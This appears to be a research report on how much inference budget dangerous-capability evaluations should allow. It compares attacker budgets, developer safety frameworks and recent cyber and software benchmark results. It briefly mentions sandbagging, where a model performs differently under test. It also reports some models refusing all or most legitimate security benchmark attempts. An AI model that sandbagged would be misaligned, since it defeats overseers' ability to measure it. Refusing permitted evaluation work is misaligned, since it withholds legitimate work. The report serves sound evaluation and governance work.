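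A developer that uses a model to improve its next model may have much more to gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, one month of progress saves about 8.3% of the computation for a training run. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If cost falls in proportion to computation, a month of progress would save about $6.5 million for GPT-4 and $16 million for Gemini Ultra.

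A developer could therefore spend up to $6.5 million on that month of progress from AI agents and still break even on a single GPT-4-sized run. At $1.20 per million tokens, this would buy 5.4 trillion tokens, although much of the money would have to go to the agents' experiments. The benefit might also exceed the saving, because a developer can use the same improvement in later runs or gain months on a competitor.

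Developers have already spent large sums on results they couldn't sell. OpenAI's larger o3-preview run on 100 puzzles would have cost $342,000 at the first published price. Anthropic's initiative to secure critical software is worth more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. That is at least 5,000 times the cost of the OpenBSD search, though the initiative covers many projects.

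A cap based on what outside attackers would spend is too low for claims about automated AI research. Suppose a tester stopped each attempt at $1,000 and concluded that the model couldn't make a month's worth of algorithmic progress. The developer could rationally spend $6.5 million on that goal, even if it divided the money among thousands of smaller runs. The tester would have learned very little about what the developer, the organization most likely to try, could achieve with the model.

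The developer's budget is also the easiest to find out. The developer knows how much inference its research teams plan to use. It can test the model at that scale or watch for the capability while the real projects run. Outsiders need to see the plan to check the developer's claim, and the developer has to repeat the test if it later gives its agents more inference.

### The objection that any cap is plausible

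A critic could say that this gives the tester too much freedom. Someone who wants to release a model can base the cap on a hacker with $400, while someone who wants to delay it can base the cap on an intelligence agency with $300 million. The second budget is 750,000 times the first. On the example curve, that would mean a difference of about 105 percentage points, more than the whole range from 0% to 100%. If both attackers are plausible, requiring a plausible adversary doesn't help set the cap.

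*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* makes a similar objection in cryptography. It argues that organizations can rarely identify their attackers, let alone measure their power, and that setting a security margin by estimating that power is virtually impossible. It proposes starting from a level of protection that people accepted in the past, and extrapolates from the assumption that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982. An AI tester could likewise start from the budget used for an earlier model that caused no serious harm, and raise it as prices fall and attackers' tools improve.

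This avoids an argument about who the attacker is, but the starting point also assumes something about attackers. Blaze and colleagues recall that when DES was first proposed, critics considered it too weak and estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key every day. Accepting DES therefore meant assuming that nobody with $20 million would build the machine, or that it wouldn't matter if they did. AI models also have a short record of past use. According to Epoch AI, skeptics of the warnings about Mythos Preview point out that GPT-5.5 matches it on several cyber benchmarks and caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence that attackers spend less than they could, but safeguards may have stopped some of them, and a successful spy would not announce the result.

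The better reply to the critic is that when an estimate names an attacker and a budget, other people can show if it is wrong. In 1996, for example, Blaze and colleagues predicted that an attacker with $300,000 would take an average of 19 days to find a DES key with off-the-shelf chips and 3 hours with custom ones. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* gives the machine's speed as 92 billion keys per second, which works out to an average of about four and a half days per key, between the two predictions. The project also showed that a group with no commercial use for the key would pay for such a machine, and the 1996 table had no row for that kind of group.

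The budgets worked out in this section are open to the same kind of challenge:

| Spender and aim | Budget | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Thief searching thousands of small smart contracts | About $1.30 per attempt | More money in the contracts, or a better way of choosing them |
| Gang with one attempt at a $100,000 prize | $5,400 to $10,800 | A measured curve with a different slope, or records of larger payments |
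| State that needs a new Chrome exploit | $500,000 per exploit | A change in the price of such exploits |
| Business replacing 20 hours of skilled work | $2,000 per success | Actual wages, or the cost of checking the output |
| Developer seeking a month of algorithmic progress | $6.5 million to $16 million | The developer's own research budget and training costs |

A tester who picks the $400 hacker to get a convenient answer has to defend that choice against published costs, such as the $20,000 OpenBSD search. This check is weakest for states, because outsiders can't inspect secret budgets and may never learn that an estimate was too low. For states, the tester can name the richest attacker the test covered and say that the claim doesn't extend to anyone with more money.

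## What safety frameworks and codes ask evaluators to match

Testers at a large AI developer choose which attacker to match based partly on the developer's frontier safety framework, which describes the people the developer is worried about. The framework often includes a sentence or two on how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities, but these rarely contain a number, so two testers can both follow them and stop at very different budgets.

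Some developers tell testers to match the resources an attacker has. Others refer to the effort an attacker would realistically make, or to the model's full capabilities regardless of who is using it. The choice matters only if the model's capability is still rising with the inference budget, in which case it can determine whether the model needs safeguards.

### OpenAI and the high end of expected effort

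Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a replacement, but OpenAI was still linking to the 2025 version on 1 September.

Under this version, evaluations should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and the best scaffolding available at the time. They may also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI says these measures approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors".

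This passage uses all three standards. "Full capability" refers to the model, "could extract" to what the attacker is able to do, and "expected elicitation" to what the attacker will probably do. The criminal group in the previous section could put $1 million into one attempt but would spend $200, and a tester could use OpenAI's wording to defend either figure. The most natural reading is the upper end of realistic effort, because OpenAI gives that as the purpose of the other measures.

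The measures specify much of the protocol but do not set the inference budget. The highest-capability setting presumably includes maximum reasoning effort, but an attacker can use that setting for one short attempt or a thousand long ones.

OpenAI also regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolding and elicitation techniques keep improving. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations with thresholds that OpenAI sets in advance. If the scores stay below those thresholds, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may still conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability, which is a claim about its ceiling, and recommend no further action. The group can request expert red-teaming or expensive outside evaluations but doesn't have to. It also weighs other evidence, so its conclusion may well be right, but a reader can't judge how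 well the automated tests support it without knowing their inference budget.

OpenAI's framework is stricter about sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than under real conditions. In that case OpenAI would either work around the problem or replace the measured score with a conservative upper bound. Stopping a test too early can also make the score too low, but OpenAI prescribes no upper bound for that.

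OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights. Its examples do not include price cuts, though cutting the price to a third would let an attacker buy three times as many tokens on the same budget. OpenAI also promises to reassess evaluations "as needed", which could cover price cuts if it decides they matter.

OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework repeats that a one-time elicitation is a lower bound and adds "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't give their size. As an example of caution, OpenAI says it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI also promises to document the foreseeable conditions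 under which its reasons for accepting a risk may stop holding. A fall in token prices would be an obvious condition to list.

### Anthropic's attackers, before and after the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's October 2024 policy described potential attackers in terms of time and money. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a passage comparing what people with basic scientific training could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The passage assumes that these people have "funding and up to one year of time to invest", but start without specialist expertise.

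A year is a generous limit. At 161 tokens per second, the faster speed in the hardware tests described earlier, a single attempt running all year would produce about 5.1 billion output tokens. The policy didn't specify an amount of funding, so it didn't establish how many such attempts the attacker could run in parallel.

Anthropic's testing that year fell well short of this. An October 2024 review of the policy, recorded in Anthropic (2026), found that some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". In best-of-N, the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to reason step by step before it answers. Both use more inference compute, so leaving them out amounts to testing at a smaller budget.

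Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had worked on the policy corrected this in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The employee said the under-elicitation had been significant, but the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have pushed them past.

Whether that argument is sound depends on how steep the curve is. On the example curve from the second section, a model that scores 5% at $2.40 per attempt, well below the 40% threshold, reaches the threshold at $217 per attempt.

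Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under the older text, Anthropic had acknowledged that its elicitation needed to match realistic attackers. The older text also required safeguards to hold against people with "realistic access levels and resources". That standard applies to the protected product, so a developer still needs a separate budget for testing what the model can do without its protections.

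Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. In its main text, Anthropic sets no rule on elicitation resources and promises only "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. The few numbers there are in the definitions of the capability thresholds.

For novel chemical and biological weapons, the threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could achieve with the model. A footnote gives the example of a program with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs, and adds that Anthropic has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual attackers. The threshold for non-novel weapons describes people with basic technical backgrounds. It specifies no budget and no longer includes the one-year time limit from the 2024 text.

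The most specific attacker budget in either company's framework is "millions of dollars". To turn that into a cap, a tester still has to guess how much of the money goes to inference rather than staff, equipment and materials, and how many attempts that share covers. If the program has $2 million and spends a tenth of it on inference, it can buy about 167 billion tokens at $1.20 per million. It could use them all in one attempt or make 1,000 attempts at $200 each, and the policy doesn't specify which the tester should imitate.

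One way for Anthropic's models to cross the threshold for automated AI research is to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". For a job that would cost $2,000 in wages, that allows up to $10,000 of inference, or 8.3 billion tokens at $1.20 per million. Under the substitution rule in the previous section, a business would spend no more than $2,000.

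A cost limit set relative to wages also doesn't need to be edited when tokens become cheaper, because the same $10,000 buys more of them and the cap in tokens rises. The threshold's second condition, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, has no cost limit. That makes sense, because a developer might pay far more than five times the wage bill for a lead over its competitors.

### What the other developers commit to

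In a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company gives reasons to believe its elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match what attackers could do.

| Company | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | Sets out several elicitation strategies in detail |
| Anthropic | 75% | Accepts the need to match realistic attackers and lists some methods, without quantities |
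| Microsoft | 75% | Same as Anthropic |
| Four companies | Above 0% | |
| Five companies, including Cohere | 0% | Show no awareness that elicitation should match attackers |

The twelve companies also include Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, G42, Magic and Naver. Cohere must be among the bottom five, because it scored 0% on all the criteria about evaluations.

Stelling and colleagues criticize Anthropic and Microsoft for offering no "quantitative specifics". The same criticism applies to OpenAI, despite its 90% score, because its framework gives no budget in tokens, dollars or attempts. They score only whether a commitment is present, without judging how good it is or whether the company keeps it. OpenAI's high score therefore shows that it wrote down how it approaches elicitation, but not that its testers spent as much as an attacker would.

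The companies did worse on a related criterion, which asks whether they track changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled or elicitation becoming cheaper. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored 50% for using information that doesn't come from tests of the model. Meta scored 25% for acknowledging that "financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse". That remark describes how a safety claim based on a dollar cap becomes outdated, but it doesn't commit Meta to retesting when prices fall.

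Regular retesting would catch some of these changes. Microsoft commits to evaluating its models again at least every six months, to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Naver's interval is three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. If token prices fall threefold a year, an attacker's money buys about 1.7 times as many tokens after six months. On the example curve, those extra tokens add about 4 percentage points. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they evaluate.

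A few commitments do mention price. One cyber scenario in the study involves stealing a company's critical intellectual property for significantly less than the black market charges for such services. A tester can set a cap by finding out what those services cost. If a comparable break-in sold for $50,000, testing up to $50,000 would cover every case where the model was cheaper.

Guidance shared across the industry is less specific. METR lists full elicitation among the elements common to the published frameworks, and describes it as an intention not to underestimate "the full capabilities of the model". Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body for the large AI developers, lists both "proper elicitation of model capabilities" and consistent testing protocols across models among the things that make an assessment valid. The two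 can conflict. A standard protocol is good for comparing models, but the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that it can badly underestimate what one of them can do.

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closer to the adversary-indexed rule. It uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to the "skills, knowledge, and resources" of different kinds of malicious actor. A tester working this way would give the model a separate score for each kind of actor, such as an amateur with a simple prompt or a skilled team with good scaffolding.

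### One attacker under four wordings

Suppose the attacker is a small team with $10,000 for an operation. The testers believe such teams typically spend about $100 on an attempt and the most persistent ones spend $500. The model follows the example curve from the second section, extended as a straight line, and tokens cost $1.20 per million. It would then reach 40% at $217, 60% at about $2,800 and 80% at about $37,000.

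| What the tester matches | Closest wording | Cap per attempt | Score | Threshold at 40% | Threshold at 60% | Threshold at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effort | Realistic attackers (Anthropic before 2026, Microsoft) | $100 | 34% | Below | Below | Below |
| High end of expected effort | OpenAI | $500 | 47% | Above | Below | Below |
| All the money available | "Millions of dollars available" (Anthropic) | $10,000 | 70% | Above | Above | Below |
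| Full capabilities | METR's common element | None | Still rising | Above | Above | Above |

No two of the four testers agree at all three thresholds. With a threshold of 60%, a tester who follows OpenAI's wording can report that the model is below it, while one who counts all the team's money has to report that the model is above it. Neither has made a mistake, even if they tested the same model with the same tools.

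The line extrapolates very far, to about 31 billion tokens at $37,000, and a real curve might flatten well before that. If this curve flattened at 35%, all four testers would agree that the model was below every threshold.

Testers can't follow the wording about full capabilities when performance keeps rising with the inference budget, because there is always a larger budget to try. The wording seems the safest because it covers every attacker, but the framework has no basis for choosing where to stop the test. Depending on how much time they have, testers can call a run "full elicitation" at 50 million tokens or at 50 billion.

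A tester who matches the attacker's available resources has a definite stopping point once the attacker's budget is known, but can end up assuming spending that makes no sense for the attacker, as with the criminal group's $1 million. The small team could spend its $10,000 on one attempt or on 100 attempts at $100 each, and none of the four wordings specifies how the tester should divide the money.

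OpenAI's "high end of expected elicitation" is probably the best of the four for misuse by outsiders, because it accounts for unusually determined attackers without assuming that every attacker spends as much as they can. But it only works if the tester writes down what the high end is. In the example, the conclusion at the 40% threshold changes somewhere between $100 and $500, and a reader of the framework alone can't tell whether OpenAI's testers had either figure in mind.

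### What developers publish about the budget

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing for major deployments, the capability evaluations in each category, and its reasons for deploying. Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports that cover the threat models, the evaluations, and their results. Neither company lists the inference budget among these items, so a report could omit it and still meet the commitments.

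Evaluators' conclusions usually leave out the inference budget. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for AI research then in force. As announced, this ceiling claim included the model and the level but no budget. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so the employee's argument from distance no longer applied to this threshold. Readers need to know the budget far more when a model is close to a threshold than when it is far below.

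On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model Astra. Three and a half weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI explained that this means the model can, "with the right tools and access", find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

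Evaluators don't need a maximum budget to make a finding like this, because the model has already shown the ability. But OpenAI's explanation covers tools and access but not cost, and the Preparedness Framework's definition of the threshold also omits cost. Someone deciding which attackers to worry about would want to know whether such an exploit costs $50 or $500,000 in inference.

OpenAI does consider cost earlier in its process, when it decides which categories of risk to track. One criterion is that people couldn't already cause the harm with older tools, including "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI could reasonably also report cost when a model crosses a threshold.

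Developers and testers can disclose budgets when they want to. AISI gave its token cap and number of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview's simulated network attack, and Anthropic gave the total cost of the OpenBSD search. Readers could use these figures to work out who might afford a similar attack. Such figures would be at least as useful beside a negative result, which shows only that the model failed within the budget tested.

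Regulators may see more than the public. The EU's AI Act lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the document it keeps for this purpose. The full document could specify an assumed attacker and a budget, which the summary's elicitation passage doesn't.

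### The case for leaving the numbers out

Developers have some good reasons for flexible wording. Anthropic writes that at this stage it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A token budget would go out of date especially quickly, because an attacker can buy more tokens with the same money whenever prices fall.

Anthropic also had trouble with precise rules, which its testers sometimes couldn't meet or could have met only by doing worse work. Its first policy required evaluations to leave a buffer, so that they would still give adequate warning after a sixfold increase in scale. The 2024 review found that the evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish this, and that the techniques of the time weren't good enough to make confident predictions about the buffer. The company had also finished a round of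 tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It extended the testing interval from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

The February 2026 rewrite went further in this direction. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic expects some readers to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that the company could always revise the policy.

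These are reasons against fixing one number of tokens for years, but they are much weaker reasons against fixing a rule. A policy could require testers to match an attacker who spends $500 per attempt, at the lowest price available on the day of the test, so the token cap would rise as prices fell. Anthropic's factor of five already works like this for research staff. Even a fixed number of tokens needn't last for years, since Anthropic updated its policy four times between February and July 2026.

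*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues more generally that safety cases based on evaluations rest on assumptions, which developers should state and defend as part of any safety plan. The attacker's assumed budget is one such assumption. The developer can leave it out of the policy and put it in each evaluation report, where it needs to be right only for that model on that date. Anthropic concedes that flexibility creates a problem, because companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Stating the assumptions would at least let readers see those differences.

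Secrecy is a more serious objection for some tests. OpenAI allows itself to redact published results for safety reasons, and Anthropic may withhold information that people could use to cause harm. If a developer announced that a model had produced a working attack plan for $3,000, attackers would learn how much they need to spend.

An attacker learns much less from a failed test. Someone who reads "no success in five attempts of 100 million tokens" learns that a small budget probably won't be enough, but not whether a larger one would be, or which prompts and tools to use. The developer can publish the budget without the tasks. It also needn't reveal its own running costs, because anyone can work out the price of an attempt from the token count and the public price list.

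If even the budget is too sensitive to publish, outside reviewers could check it privately. Anthropic's policy provides for reviewers to read a nearly unredacted report and comment publicly on whether it contains enough information. But the policy requires this review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, asks for one. A report on a model below that threshold could therefore omit the budget of a biological evaluation without triggering a required review. The annual compliance review might not catch the omission, because it covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were right.

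Developers also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a developer promised 100 million tokens per attempt and stopped at 50 million, the breach would be visible in its logs. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had failed to approximate "expected elicitation". Because the law doesn't require specific commitments, cautious lawyers have a reason to take the numbers out. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring every developer to report its budget and assumed attacker, while letting each one choose and defend its own figures.

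## How measured capability changes as the cap is raised

Leaving the budget out of a published result matters only if a larger budget would have changed the score. Since late 2025, testers have checked this by raising their caps far above the usual limits. The extra budget added almost nothing to scores on some tasks, but on others it added more than ten percentage points or let a model finish an attack that no model had finished before.

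Many of these larger caps are still cheap. In Zhang's scheme, an attacker in the lowest financial tier has up to $1,000 to spend on one target. At the second section's price of $1.20 per million tokens, $1,000 buys about 833 million tokens, though the newest models may cost more.

### Hacking challenges at 50 million tokens

In a study published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each used part of their private sets of cybersecurity tasks to test models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. AISI used compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work so that a long attempt fits into what the model can read at once, and Irregular used a similar method.

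Previously, extra budget had rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older ones gained less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a set of 71 tasks, the size of AISI's collection of short challenges, that would be about six tasks. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have listed them as too hard for the models.

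An average AISI run cost around $10, so the modest attacker could pay for about a hundred. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most of the hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. Both caps are therefore well below what this attacker could afford. Scores also kept improving past 50 million tokens, as AISI later reported that the latest models score higher with more than 100 million.

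AISI made too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. It also couldn't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. This makes the gain harder to explain, but it hardly matters to an attacker, who can use both.

### Gains beyond the usual limits

McFadyen and colleagues extended the question to other subjects in June 2026. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks, and added existing AISI results for two cybersecurity tests. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the researchers told the model whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, gave it a partial score. In the other, they told it only that its answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers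 per attempt.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest usual limit and the study's own cap, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column divides the gain by log10(cap / usual limit) so that gains from budget increases of different sizes can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Study's cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
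| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks flat because its cap was only 1.4 times the usual limit. Its scores rose more steeply per tenfold increase in budget than those on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The slope of 9.2 per tenfold increase is a rough figure because it comes from such a narrow range of budgets.

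The spread across models on FrontierMath is almost as large as the average gain. These curves can't fall, so some models must have gained very little and others much more than 12 points. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. But the test has only 12 problems, so a model that starts solving one more of them in every attempt gains 8 points.

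At $1.20 per million tokens, the caps in the table cost between $6 and $36 per attempt, again far below the modest attacker's means.

### Why 25% and 1 point can both be right

In its blog post on this research, AISI reports that a larger budget raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues show a gain of about 1 point on one of the two software benchmarks and less on the other. The results differ because the blog post's comparison starts at 1 million tokens and goes to 10 million, whereas the paper's starts at the highest limit that published evaluations normally use.

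For SWE-Bench Pro, the two ranges don't overlap, because the blog's ends at 10 million tokens and the paper's begins at 16 million. For TerminalBench, they overlap only from 7.3 million to 10 million. Published limits on these benchmarks go as low as 473,000 and 932,000 tokens, so 1 million is also a realistic starting point. A tester would have missed a large gain by using one of the low limits, but very little by using the highest.

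AISI's 25% increase could be in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. The models ended up solving about two thirds of the tasks, so their score at 1 million tokens was around 42% if the increase is in percentage points and 53% if it is relative. Either increase is large enough to change a judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Time horizons

AISI also reports its cybersecurity results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

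AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. A reader who saw only the first figure might conclude that these models can't yet reliably complete hacking tasks that take a morning, while the second suggests they can complete tasks longer than a full working day. At $1.20 per million tokens, raising the cap increases the maximum cost from $3 to $60.

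A fixed cap shortens the horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, separates this effect from inference scaling, where a model does better at the same task by using more compute. For tasks that are easy to check, the post suggests that eight times the compute might double the horizon. At that rate, AISI's twentyfold increase would have lengthened the horizon less than threefold, instead of sevenfold.

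The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate, and the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the estimate extends beyond anything AISI tested, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI writes that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate". It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt with the low cap. That is hard to reconcile with a horizon of only 2 hours, unless the model often failed shorter tasks or the two estimates cover different models.

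The cap also changes how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra budget. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every four months at the low cap would double every two and a half months at the high one. By comparison, AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

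AISI keeps the low cap for these trends so that models stay comparable, but a developer shouldn't quote the resulting horizon as the longest task a model can do.

### Simulated network attacks

A hacking challenge usually tests one skill, but a real intrusion takes many steps in sequence. AISI built *The Last Ones* to test whether a model can complete such a sequence. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The minimum of 30 million tokens mentioned earlier would cost $36 at the assumed price.

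Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. AISI reports that this version also completed *Cooling Tower*, a second simulated attack that the earlier version had failed, in three of ten attempts. A claim about the most the first version could do would, within weeks or months, have been wrong for the newer model of the same name.

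At $1.20 per million tokens, the cap of 100 million tokens costs $120. Even at five times that price, it would fit within the modest attacker's $1,000, so the failed attempts don't rule out success for that attacker. It is less clear how much a larger budget would help. AISI expected the first version of Mythos Preview to keep improving past the cap. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's curve had levelled off at a high number of steps, though three of the five models they examined were still improving.

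These networks had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts did not count against the model, so using extra tokens carried no risk. In a defended network, a longer attempt gives defenders more chances to notice it, so the model would probably achieve less with the same budget.

AISI has since built harder simulations, including one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested all three with their cyber safeguards switched off. Sol's failures are evidence of a limit on its capability only for budgets up to the one it had.

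### What the next dollar buys

Most of these tests measure the budget in tokens, but Kassianik and colleagues set it in dollars, with a limit of $2.10 for each attempt at Cybench, a public set of 39 hacking challenges. Each model attempted every challenge three times. The researchers then rescored the completed attempts, counting only successes that had cost $0.80 or less.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points | 95% interval |
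|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 | 0.0 to 6.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 | 4.3 to 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 10.3 to 29.1 |

DeepSeek v4 Flash leads Opus 4.8 by 20 points at $0.80 and by 12 points at $2.10. GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved nearly everything, so its result doesn't show how it would perform with a larger budget on harder challenges.

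The models weren't told their budgets, so a real limit of $0.80 would have produced the same successes. But a model told it had only $0.80 might have worked differently. METR recommends telling people and agents how much they can spend, since someone with a day plans differently from someone with a week. If models were told their budgets, part of the gain from a higher cap might disappear because they would do better at the lower one.

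Kassianik and colleagues give GPT-5.5's cost as $1.16 per solved challenge, but they seem to have divided the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the number of challenges solved in an average round. Their $94.58 total for Opus 4.8 suggests this, because 39 attempts capped at $2.10 could cost at most $81.90. Dividing by the successes in all three rounds gives about $0.39 per success for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek v4 Flash's successes cost an average of $0.34 each under the lower cap, but the 12 additional successes under the higher cap cost about $1.53 each. An adversary looking for any easy target would stop at $0.80, though one who needed one of those 12 successes would be willing to pay more.

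The modest attacker could afford 476 attempts at $2.10 each, so this cap is far too low to support a claim that a model can't solve a challenge.

Two of the lowest scores were caused by refusals rather than the budget cap. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt and scored zero, as it would have with a cap of $2,100. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. It scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole increase to verification, because the service may have changed in other ways between the runs.

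The models also did defensive work, in which an agent searches the security records of a past intrusion to answer questions about it. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although the model made about 500 more tool calls. The extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had overlooked the important evidence.

### Software projects that take days

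An early test on software tasks gave reason to doubt that larger budgets always help. In February 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. The horizon hadn't clearly stopped rising at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. If the horizon had grown at the rate AISI found in hacking, the fourfold increase in budget would have made it about two and a half times as long. However, 32 million tokens cost only about $38 at the assumed price, well within the modest attacker's means.

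Epoch AI and METR then built a benchmark for much longer tasks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* explains that the model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and reproduce its output exactly. In the original study, most attempts could use up to 1 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) contrasts this with the many software benchmarks that cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led in June, solving 56% of the tasks.

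Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, even two weeks would cost $8,000, so a business could have paid 30 times as much and still broken even. A tester who capped spending at $10 would have recorded a failure. Under the strict scoring rule, the rebuild also counts as a failure, because the best versions of the program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

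The most expensive run that Epoch AI mentions lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, more than the modest attacker could pay. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, the only cap among these tests that would clearly cost more than $1,000 to reach. That many tokens would cost $2,000 at 20 cents per million and $12,000 at $1.20.

But the leaderboard also limits each attempt to seven days, which would have stopped the 19-day run. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens at each step would have to take a step every six seconds for a week to use 10 billion. Many attempts will probably run out of time first, so a tester who reported only the token cap would overstate how many tokens the model could use.

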